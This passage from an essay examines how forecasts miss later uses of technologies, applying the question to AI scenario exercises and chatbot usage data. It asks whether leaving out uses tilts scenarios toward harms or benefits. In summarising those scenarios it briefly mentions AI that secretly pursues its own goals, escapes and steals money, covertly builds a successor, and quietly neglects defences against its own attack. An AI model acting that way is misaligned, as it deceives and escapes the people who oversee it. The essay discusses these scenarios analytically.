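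Medicine has better records of new uses, because doctors publish them. Rosenberg notes that aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks. Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel counted such uses in *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies* (2006). They searched the medical literature for further uses of the 29 new drugs that American regulators approved in 1998, and found 143 within five years, nearly five per drug.

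Many of those uses may not have worked. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford examined 160 common drugs and estimated that 21 per cent of their use in 2001 was for conditions the regulator had not approved. For 73 per cent of that use, there was little or no scientific support. Some unapproved uses may also have been foreseen, since a company can know about a use and decide not to pay for the trials.

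The uses of drugs are also easier to list than those of electricity, because doctors already have a catalogue of diseases and a new use usually matches an existing drug with an existing disease. A pharmacologist could in principle go through the catalogue line by line, which Kauffman says nobody can do for the uses of a screwdriver. Some uses of the laser, by contrast, had to wait for optical fibre and digital sound. The drug figures are therefore evidence that uses multiply quickly after a product goes on sale, but their percentages can't be applied to other technologies.

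Research on overconfidence gives another reason to make the allowance larger than feels natural. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 per cent of the time. Slovic and colleagues report that it falls outside 20 to 50 per cent of the time. These experiments tested numerical estimates, not missing categories, so they can't settle whether the right allowance is 30 per cent or 50. But they suggest that a forecaster's feeling that 2 per cent is about right for surprises is unreliable.

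### Testing the remedies

One remedy, with a fairly good record, is to describe functions rather than products. In a magazine issue on cable television, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company that worked mainly for the American military, described homes and offices with terminals providing "mail, professional advice, computational assistance, cashless transactions" and emergency help. Coltman (1972), in *MITRE Matrix*, admitted that electronic mail was "still far off". Nearly all of these functions eventually arrived, though over a different network from the one MITRE was designing.

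The method has two weaknesses. Functions are easy to name, so a list will include many that are never achieved, even clear ones such as Crookes's control of the weather. A function can also be too general to be useful. "People will communicate" would have covered the telephone, radio and social networks, but it would not have helped an investor decide to build any of them.

A second remedy is to ask different people. Biologists have a technique for counting fish that seems well suited to checking whether this has worked. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and *m* of the second catch have marks, the lake holds about *n*₁*n*₂/*m* fish. One could treat two forecasters' lists of uses as the two catches. If the lists overlap almost completely, the forecasters have probably found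 nearly all the uses.

The home-network forecasts are a good test of the formula because the later uses are known. Baran clearly named nine of the sixteen uses in the table and the 1982 study clearly named eight, with seven in common. The formula therefore estimates a total of 9 × 8 / 7, or about ten uses. The two forecasts together had named ten, so someone using the formula would have concluded that nothing important was missing, although six of the sixteen uses were.

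The formula assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Baran had co-founded the institute that produced the 1982 study, and both forecasts treated the household mainly as a customer for services. Two forecasters with the same blind spot will agree and become more confident as a result, so asking more people helps only if they would make different mistakes.

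People who use the technology are the most likely to see something different. DeMonaco and his colleagues traced the origins of the 143 new drug uses and found that practising clinicians had discovered 82 of them (57 per cent) independently of drug companies and university research. There is also some evidence from manufacturing. In a 2002 study of the American company 3M, Gary Lilien and colleagues compared ordinary product ideas with ideas the company had developed by consulting "lead users", customers who have a need before most of the market does. Managers forecast average annual sales of $146 million after five years for the lead-user projects, about eight times the forecast for the ordinary ideas. Because these were forecasts and not sales, the study is better evidence that lead users suggest different ideas than that the ideas succeed.

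Lewis Billig, who directed one of MITRE's three groups working on cable, told the magazine that some of the new services were already obvious but that others, "probably most", would "arise from innovations by those who will use the new systems". This was a good forecast of what happened on computer networks, where users wrote much of the early software for themselves. It was also unusual, because Billig predicted where the unnamed uses would come from without trying to name them, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to it.

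However, Billig's remark does not indicate how many uses would surprise everybody. Users can be the first to build something that forecasters named years earlier, as happened with electronic mail. He also gave no date and no way of counting, so nobody could have shown that he was wrong.

The third remedy, reserving probability for unnamed uses, requires more than a blank line marked "other", since the fault-tree participants had one, along with a warning, and still neglected it. A forecaster could instead set the reserved probability first, based on the record of older technologies, and then list specific uses and divide the remainder among them. This should make forecasters less likely to assign the whole 100 per cent to a few vivid uses, though no experiment appears to have tested it on forecasts of technology.

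A reserve for unknown uses can change a decision even though it doesn't identify any of them. Suppose a company expects the uses it can name to fill 600 units of a network's capacity by 2045. If it reserves 40 per cent of total demand for uses it cannot name, those 600 units are the other 60 per cent, and it should plan for 1,000. It should also avoid equipment that can carry only the named services. To make the reserve testable, the company would have to write down its list of named uses, the date and who will judge the result, and accept that it was wrong if the named uses turn out to account for nearly all demand.

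MITRE's engineers partly worked this way. They called their description of the wired city "a prospectus, not a prediction", and Coltman describes their three cable projects as broad frameworks within which other people could innovate. For one project, the engineers studied an Air Force base near Boston because it resembled a small city, with offices, housing, schools and shops in one place. Richard Witt, who led that project, said the team was not limiting itself to one class of hardware. The base was a sensible place to watch people find uses for a network, but its residents could hardly have shown the engineers what millions of strangers would do with one.

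## Whether AI scenarios leave out later inventions

In 1972, MITRE's engineers planned for uses they could not name. People who write AI scenarios have the same problem. They usually publish their methods, so we can check which uses they named, which questions they started from, and whether they left room for anything else.

### Five British futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British civil servants five scenarios for testing their policies. The office developed its method for a first edition in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then removed the combinations that made no sense, and the experts voted for the best five of the remaining 13.

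The 2026 edition rewrites the stories around six factors, each scored from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can access it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how much countries cooperate.

In Slow Burn, progress slows and few firms integrate AI successfully. Open Frontier has similar AI, but it spreads further, including to criminals, because anyone can download cheap models. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay in charge of most tasks in Augmented Growth, while firms replace people with AI in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and secretly pursues its own goals.

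None of the six factors covers what new things people will do with AI. Adoption comes closest, but it concerns how broadly people use AI, how much autonomy they give it, whether they trust it and how this affects society. The labour factor includes whether companies create many new jobs, but the jobs named in the stories mostly involve integrating, auditing and overseeing AI, or doing manual or face-to-face work.

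Two different countries could therefore get the same six scores. Suppose half of all firms use AI in both. In one country, those firms produce the same reports and invoices as before at lower cost. In the other, they have built services that nobody offered in 2026, and those services employ a tenth of the workforce. A minister for education or trade would want to know which outcome to plan for but couldn't learn that from the scores.

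An annex compares how fast AI spreads in the scenarios with how fast older technologies spread. In Slow Burn, AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, in Open Frontier at the pace of the internet, and in Augmented Growth at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s. The annex compares only speed, and knowing how quickly factories bought electric motors would not have revealed that owners would eventually rearrange the machines.

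The office partly allows for later inventions. One of its main findings is that even if progress slows sharply, companies could gain from "finding new ways to integrate and productise AI systems". It also discusses how AI might combine with quantum computing, engineering biology and neuroscience, although mainly as a way to improve AI or speed up research.

The clearest allowance for later inventions is in the economic outlook for Augmented Growth, where the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. The first gains come from fitting AI into existing work. Once these run out, growth depends on breakthroughs in materials, life sciences and energy. The office names these fields but not the products, so the unnamed uses are included only as part of the growth figure. The office does not say how much of that growth they account for.

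Officials can also add uses themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care took three of the stories and asked clinicians, regulators and others what each would mean for patients and staff. The history of drugs suggests that people who do the work are a good source of new uses. But the department mostly wanted to test its strategy, and the office's published account of the exercise mentions no new use that came out of it.

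### The European scenarios and *AI 2027*

For *The future of AI*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, researchers identified 25 factors that could change important decisions. They reduced these to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China sign a safety agreement. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the implausible and less relevant combinations, grouped the rest, and wrote five stories with two endings each.

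The Centre for Future Generations considered a question about uptake, defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, but left it out. It explains that the number of users depends heavily on what AI can do, who develops it and how safe it is, so a separate question would add little. This reasoning is reasonable for the number of users but works less well for what they use AI for. The phone that Gates described in 1995 could have had the same capabilities and the same number of owners with or without ride-hailing.

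The researchers also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models spread without large-scale misuse. They did so because they judged misuse "more relevant for anticipatory governance and policy decisions", not because they thought such futures unlikely. The scenarios therefore lack a setting in which many people could have found harmless new uses for models they were free to modify.

Even so, their stories contain more everyday detail than the British ones. Accountants reconcile statements with AI, novelists write with it, and estate agents produce personalised listings. The researchers also consider how people might react, whereas Wells changed everything in the house but left the marriage as it was. After an AI system escapes and steals $140,000, "AI-refusers" hold gatherings without technology and support businesses that promise service only from humans.

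One ending explicitly allows for later products that we may not be able to understand. By 2031, its factories are making "seemingly alien goods essential to equally alien production chains". A policymaker can't do much with this, since the story doesn't indicate whether people want the goods, what they replace or who might be hurt by them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about one future, with two endings. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so we can judge it as a forecast as well as a story.

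Most of *AI 2027* is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research, and about the rivalry this causes between the United States and China. Ordinary users appear mainly in July 2027, when the company releases a cheap model. Game players then get lifelike characters to talk to, and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. *AI 2027* also mentions "an explosion of new apps" but does not name any of them. A forecast from 2007 could have covered the iPhone's App Store in much the same way, without naming any of the apps.

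The authors have since revised their dates several times. According to a November 2025 note, their single most likely year for human-level AI had been 2027, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because their models and evidence had improved.

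The group's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, changes the policy as well as the dates. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the problems the slower schedule is meant to ease, including loss of control, concentrated power and massive job losses. People would also have over a decade to find uses for AI, so later inventions would matter much more than in a scenario that ends within three years.

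### Counting the uses

The table lists the uses named in the three exercises. The counts are the author's own. A use counts only if somebody in the story itself uses AI for that purpose, so statements about AI's abilities or its number of users are excluded. Closely related tasks share a row. A use is "existing" if people or ordinary software did the same thing for the same purpose before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, however slowly or badly. It is a benefit or a harm according to how the stories mainly present it, leaving aside any job losses. The count for *AI 2027* stops in September 2027, before the two endings.

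| Use | UK scenarios | European scenarios | *AI 2027* | New or existing | Harm or benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software and designing products | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Both |
| Discovering drugs and materials | Yes | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
| Diagnosis and care plans | Yes | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
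| Teaching and coaching | No | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
| Legal drafting | Yes | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
| Accounts and financial analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| Errands, shopping and scheduling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| Looking things up and getting advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| Marketing, hiring and customer service | Yes | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
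| Writing, from emails to fiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| Games and personalised entertainment | No | Yes | Yes | Existing | Both |
| Companionship and therapy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing, arguably new | Both |
| Factory work, logistics and robots | Yes | Yes | No | Existing | Benefit |
| Defending computer systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Benefit |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Harm |
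| Propaganda and false news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Harm |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Harm |
| Military planning, surveillance and drones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Harm |
| Advising leaders or running organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing | Both |
| Supervising other AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | New | Benefit |
| Consulting whole populations about their future | No | Yes | No | Existing, arguably new | Benefit |

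Only one of the 22 uses (5 per cent) is clearly new: using AI to supervise other AI. People need this only because they have built so much AI, just as they needed antivirus software only after they had computers and networks. Two other uses are debatable. People have always looked for company, but a machine that millions treat as a friend might count as a new use. Governments have long held polls and referendums, but not a continuous conversation with everybody about where civilisation should go. Counting both as new raises the share to 14 per cent.

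The share depends on how finely one divides the rows, as it did for home networks. Splitting office work into twenty occupations would lower it. The share also depends on what counts as a "use". In the darkest European ending, AI systems secretly negotiate a compromise between their goals and build a successor to carry it out. This is certainly new, but no person chose to use the systems for it.

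Fourteen of the uses are benefits, four are harms and four are both. These counts are weak evidence of whether the scenarios lean toward benefits or harms, because a single harm, such as a war, can dominate a story while a benefit gets half a sentence.

The scenario writers seem to have worked much as Paul Baran did in 1971, starting from existing jobs and considering which of them AI could do. Baran clearly named nine of the sixteen internet uses in the earlier table. If AI follows the same pattern, most of the uses in these scenarios will come about, but many others will be missing from them.

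### A formula with no place for new products

Economists have a more exact way to leave out later inventions. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He used a standard result, Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

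Similarly, if a family spends 5 per cent of its budget on bread and bread becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the family is better off by about 0.5 per cent.

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect about 19.9 per cent of tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23 per cent of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so he put the overall saving at 14.4 per cent. The gain is then

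0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. He reduced this to 0.53 per cent because many of the remaining tasks would be harder to learn than those in the experiments.

A product that nobody has invented has no share of today's economy and no present cost to reduce, so the formula gives it a gain of zero whatever saving one assumes. For example, suppose that in 1900 a furniture factory spent 2 per cent of its costs on power, and an electric motor cut that bill by a quarter. The formula gives a gain of 0.5 per cent. If the owner later moved to a single-storey building and saved 15 per cent of all costs by arranging the machines in order, the first calculation would have missed nearly all of the gain. These figures are invented, but David and Devine described the same sequence in real factories.

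Acemoglu knew about the omission. He discusses new tasks in the paper and warns that some, such as manipulating people online, could be harmful. He also thought AI was unlikely to transform science enough within ten years to change the result. The short horizon makes the omission less serious, since a product that arrives in 2040 can't raise output in 2034. But the experiments he used tested models much weaker than today's, so both numbers he multiplied may be too low even for existing tasks.

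Later estimates mostly use the same structure with different numbers. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise productivity and output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. The same year, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal, Laengle and Schief estimated a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the most exposed large economies, including the United States and Britain.

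In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used 100,000 conversations to estimate that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. Even 1.0 points is more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, which works out at less than 0.1 points a year, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different measures of productivity.

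All of this disagreement is about how many existing tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. Anthropic's researchers pointed out that the big gains from electricity and computing came from reorganising production, which their method does not measure. Acemoglu has since written *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with David Autor and Simon Johnson, about designing AI to give people new and valuable work. So the economists who use the formula see value in new tasks but have no good way to put a number on it.

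A forecaster could add an allowance for unnamed uses. If these made up 40 per cent of the total gain, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent would become 0.66 / 0.6, or 1.1 per cent. That is still small, and 40 per cent is probably too much for a single decade. Over thirty or forty years, the allowance could easily matter more than anything else in the calculation.

### The case for forecasting capability

The scenario writers have a good defence, because AI may differ from every earlier general-purpose technology. An electric motor only turns a shaft, so its effects depend on what people attach to it. A system that can do most cognitive work can be put to any use that consists of such work, including uses nobody has listed. On this view, "AI can do whatever a remote worker can do" is a better forecast than a list of a thousand uses, just as forecasters wouldn't predict the effect of a million educated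 immigrants by listing every task they might do.

Lasers weren't practical for long-distance communication until people at Corning made clear enough glass fiber. An AI that can do research could work on the complementary inventions it needs itself. If so, the most useful thing to forecast is when AI will be able to do this, and the AI Futures Project spends most of its effort on that question.

Scenario writers can also say that they do not aim to describe the future completely. An official protecting a power station from hackers needs to know how good the hackers' AI will be, and a longer list of consumer products would not help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, compares AI scenarios to military contingency plans. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it would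 be serious and demanding, even if they think it unlikely. They can prepare for AI scenarios in the same way without agreeing on probabilities, and preparing for a hard case often helps in easier ones.

This argument is convincing for emergencies. It is also convincing for the main British stories, which describe 2030, because four years is a short time for complementary inventions to appear. It is less convincing for the outlook to 2040 that follows each story, and for *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate. It does not help anyone who uses a scenario to decide what schools should teach or which industries to support.

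The argument from capability is weaker if AI can invent. AI should then produce new products faster than people did, so more of the economy would soon consist of things that no present list contains. The alien goods in the European story are an example. Capability may therefore be the best thing to forecast until AI takes over most research, but anyone writing a scenario that continues for ten years after that has to allow for more unnamed uses than Baran did.

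Knowing what a technology can do is not enough to predict what people will want, either, as AT&T found with the Picturephone. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. An AI could do market research, and might do it better than Sony did, but it would still need customers to try the product and managers, regulators and neighbours to allow it.

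Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made the more general form of this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones.

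Deciding what a new technology is for is a very open-ended task. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, a firm that puts an AI worker in each existing job is like a mill owner who bought one large electric motor and kept the old drive shafts. Most of the benefit would come later, after people had worked out a different way to run the firm, and a scenario based on capability would leave it out.

AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Those dates now look late, because forecasters have since moved their estimates much earlier. The wording of a question can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but that alone would not account for a gap of 69 years. Full automation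 of labour also requires companies to put the machines to work.

However, slow organisational change does not make future uses any easier to list, though it gives people more time to watch what users do and revise the scenarios. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise decision-makers to stay flexible and set clear triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or doing more than half of AI research. It would be easy to add a trigger for new uses, such as a service that did not exist in 2026 reaching a hundred million users. The review also suggests bringing historians of technology into AI forecasting, and they would presumably want a trigger of this kind.

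### Chatbots and old ciphers

AI has been in wide use long enough for an early test. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The table compares their results with forecasts made before 2022. OpenAI listed likely applications when it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and again in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford discussed uses in medicine, law and education, and Kokotajlo wrote the story *What 2026 Looks Like*.

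| What people used ChatGPT for | Share of messages | Who named it before 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing, editing and translating | 28% | OpenAI, 2019 and 2020 |
| Practical guidance, including tutoring, health and how-to advice | 28% | Stanford, 2021, for tutoring and health |
| Looking up information | 21% | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Technical help, mostly programming | 8% | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Making images and other media | 6% | OpenAI, 2021, as a demonstration |
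| Chat, relationships and role-play | 4% | Kokotajlo, 2021 |
| Other | 5% | Not applicable |

The uses on OpenAI's two lists account for 57 per cent of messages. Adding the images and the chat brings the total to 67 per cent, and counting all the practical guidance as foreseen brings it to 95 per cent. The first two figures are close to those for electricity and home networks, where forecasters clearly named half to two-thirds of the uses, although here each use is weighted by its number of messages. The categories are also very broad, which makes the forecasters look better.

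People foresaw the first uses of chatbots quite well, as the trade press foresaw the use of transistors in hearing aids and radios, but they were worse at predicting how common each use would be. Work accounted for 27 per cent of messages by June 2025, down from 47 per cent a year earlier, whereas more than half of the uses in the three scenario exercises are kinds of paid work. The British annex cites what appears to be the same study for the number of people who use ChatGPT, but omits what they use it for.

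Kokotajlo and his co-authors also mention no uses among the forecasts they cite as successes. They credit his 2021 story with predicting two technical methods, American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. The story did include some uses, such as AI-written propaganda and chatbots that people would talk to for fun.

ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when the data ended, so the test provides little evidence about inventions that take longer to develop. It also excludes companies that build AI into their own products, where such inventions are most likely to appear.

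A smaller and odder use became common in the autumn of 2026, when amateurs began solving historical ciphers with general-purpose AI. Agence France-Presse reported in October that an engineer, Carter Church, had decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

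Old ciphers do not appear in OpenAI's lists or in any of the three scenario exercises, but specialists had seen the possibility long before. In 2011 Kevin Knight, Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer used methods from machine translation to read the Copiale cipher, the coded book of an eighteenth-century German secret society. Megyesi later led DECRYPT, a project to build software that would decode historical manuscripts automatically. A thorough search would therefore have found this use years ahead, though in a field that few AI forecasters read. The specialists expected to need software made for the purpose, but Church used a general product that people also used for everyday tasks such as editing emails.

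## Whether the omission tilts AI scenarios toward harms or benefits

A set of forecasts or scenarios is tilted if it leans systematically toward harms or toward benefits. Decoding a letter to one of Napoleon's generals is a small benefit, so a scenario that left out amateur code-breaking was very slightly too pessimistic. If the surprise of that autumn had been a new way to swindle pensioners, the same scenario would have been too optimistic. Whether leaving out uses creates a tilt depends on whether the missing uses would mostly have been harmful or beneficial, and people have argued for both answers.

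### Losses that people can count

Watkins and Sutherland predicted the dial telephone around 1900 without mentioning the women whose work it would replace, though anyone who had thought of those women could have counted them. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities that AT&T switched to dial service between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working, and those who did work had often moved to lower-paid occupations.

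But young women who grew up later in the same cities were about as likely to have jobs as young women elsewhere, because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. A forecaster in 1920 could have counted the operators' jobs at a telephone exchange, but had no similar way to count the secretaries who would be hired later.

The simplest argument that scenarios lean toward harm is that losses are easier to identify than gains. Losses fall on existing jobs and institutions, so a writer can name them, interview the people concerned and estimate how many there are. Many of the gains go to people who don't yet know they will benefit, and some depend on inventions not yet made. If a scenario lists the tasks AI will take over but omits the new work, AI will look worse for workers than it is likely to be.

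The argument does not justify leaving out the losses. Most of the operators who lost their jobs were not the women who became secretaries, so a complete scenario would have included both groups. The argument also depends on new work appearing this time, which the history of the telephone can't guarantee.

There is some direct evidence that people find bad AI futures easier to picture. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 non-STEM undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

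Students described bad futures quickly and in detail, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third named a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. More than half said the negative future was easier to talk about.

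The good futures were mostly short and vague. Health care and education would improve, and robots would cook and wash the dishes. The students mainly extended conveniences that already existed, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled lights. Those in the second group drew more on their own experience of AI, but many still had trouble imagining a good future. Vicsek and Pinter think the students wanted to imagine something better but lacked stories to build on, since films offer plenty of disasters and hardly any detailed utopias.

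However, the students did not generally expect the disasters they described. Most thought films exaggerated real problems, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. They thought a moderately pleasant future with helpful robots was more achievable. So the scenarios people imagined could tilt strongly toward harm while their predictions tilted little or not at all.

The students were also young, educated, urban lay people. Unlike a student in an interview, professional scenario writers have methods for finding material, but the interviews cannot show whether those methods remove the imbalance. The interviews may be more relevant to readers of scenarios than to writers, since a reader who already associates the bad ending with a film will probably remember that ending better.

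### Spam filters and other defences

Many harms shrink because somebody invents a defence, and a defence is as hard to foresee as any other later invention. Spam is an example. In 1975 Jon Postel, an engineer on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, wrote a one-page memo called *On the Junk Mail Problem*. He pointed out that a computer on the network had no way to refuse messages from a particular sender, and suggested letting it turn away senders that are misbehaving "or are simply annoying".

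By the early 2000s advertisers and swindlers were sending so much junk that some people feared email would become useless. Mehran Sahami and colleagues had proposed a better kind of filter in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham made the idea popular with his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. The program counts how often each word appears in a user's junk and in the user's wanted mail. Suppose that, going by one word alone, a message has a 90 per cent chance of being spam, and going by another it has an 80 per cent chance. If the words are independent clues and spam is as common as wanted mail, the combined chance is

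(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and threw away none of his wanted mail.

Roughly half of the world's email is still spam, but Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1 per cent of the average inbox in Gmail, its email service. Somebody in 1995 who correctly predicted the amount of spam but did not allow for better filters would have expected half of the messages in an inbox to be junk, about 500 times the share Google reported. The harm did not fall as much, because the messages that get past a filter include some of the most dangerous. In 2023 Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to a single type of email fraud, in which criminals pose as somebody the victim does business with.

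Postel's memo shows that a forecaster can sometimes allow for a defence without inventing it. He described what the filter should do, more than twenty years before anyone worked out a good way to do it.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario leaves out defences. In its darker ending, AI systems release a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030 and kill almost everybody. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to protect themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of those cures should be able to protect itself from germs much better than ours can.

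His defences against disease include better ventilation, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, and tests that tell people within hours that they are infected. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

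A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18, the product of the three factors, leaves between 0.7 and 1 new infections per case, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1. The three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures do not overlap and that nearly everybody has them. Buterin accepts that many of his defences would be unrealistic to install quickly in the world of 2025. But he says that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and lamps in buildings.

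Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the second-strongest AI might not be on our side. In the ending that Buterin criticises, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AIs that could build the defences are the ones planning the attack, so they could neglect the few projects that would stop them while drawing attention to the others. Kokotajlo also thought a six-month lead might be too much for the defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, doubted this because a takeover and building physical infrastructure would both take years.

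They disagreed less than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that slower progress would leave more room for defences. He also expected real events to be messier than the scenario, which was written under pressure to be short and simple. They disagree mostly about who would control the best AI, and a longer list of inventions would not help settle that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, raised a more general objection in the same discussion. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. In his view, societies usually do not build defences in advance, and sometimes not even after a disaster.

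The history of spam partly supports him. Engineers knew of the problem in 1975, and good filters became common about thirty years later. Leaving out defences therefore exaggerates harms in 2045 more than harms in 2028. It also exaggerates recurring harms more than permanent ones, because a late spam filter still blocks future spam, while a vaccine is useless once everyone has died. AI scenarios don't leave out defences altogether, since all three exercises counted earlier include AI that protects computer systems.

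### The safe refrigerant

The opposite argument is that scenarios tilt toward benefits because forecasts often come from people selling the technology. Many of the people who predicted an electrical future had lamps or generators to sell, and AT&T paid for the advertisements that predicted many of the smartphone's uses. Companies have good reasons to describe the benefits to customers, but few to describe possible harms to other people. Even a frank promoter could miss a harm that depended on later discoveries.

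Early electric refrigerators used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people at home. In 1928 General Motors, which then owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, had the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues look for a safer refrigerant. They chose a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, later sold as Freon. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 Midgley breathed in the gas and used it to blow out a candle, which showed that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable.

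He was right on both points. Manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators and air conditioners, and after the Second World War into spray cans, which became one of the largest uses. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of the gas in the air over the Atlantic. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that it presented "no conceivable hazard".

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the hazard the following year. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from that light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production.

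Midgley's team had tested for the harms that earlier refrigerants caused, much as Baran listed services that banks and libraries already offered. Clarke would call this a failure of imagination, because nobody in 1930 knew the relevant chemistry. The scale of the damage also depended on a later use, the spray can. Freon was itself a defence, invented because earlier refrigerants could poison people, so counting every future defence as a pure reduction in harm overstates how much defences help.

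Deliberate harms often need complementary inventions. In 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk labelled as containing information about AIDS. A program on the disk later hid the files on their computers and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. The scheme was a poor business because victims had to mail the money to an address that the police could find. Such programs, now called ransomware, became a large criminal industry only in the 2010s, when cryptocurrency let criminals quickly collect payments from strangers while hiding their own identities.

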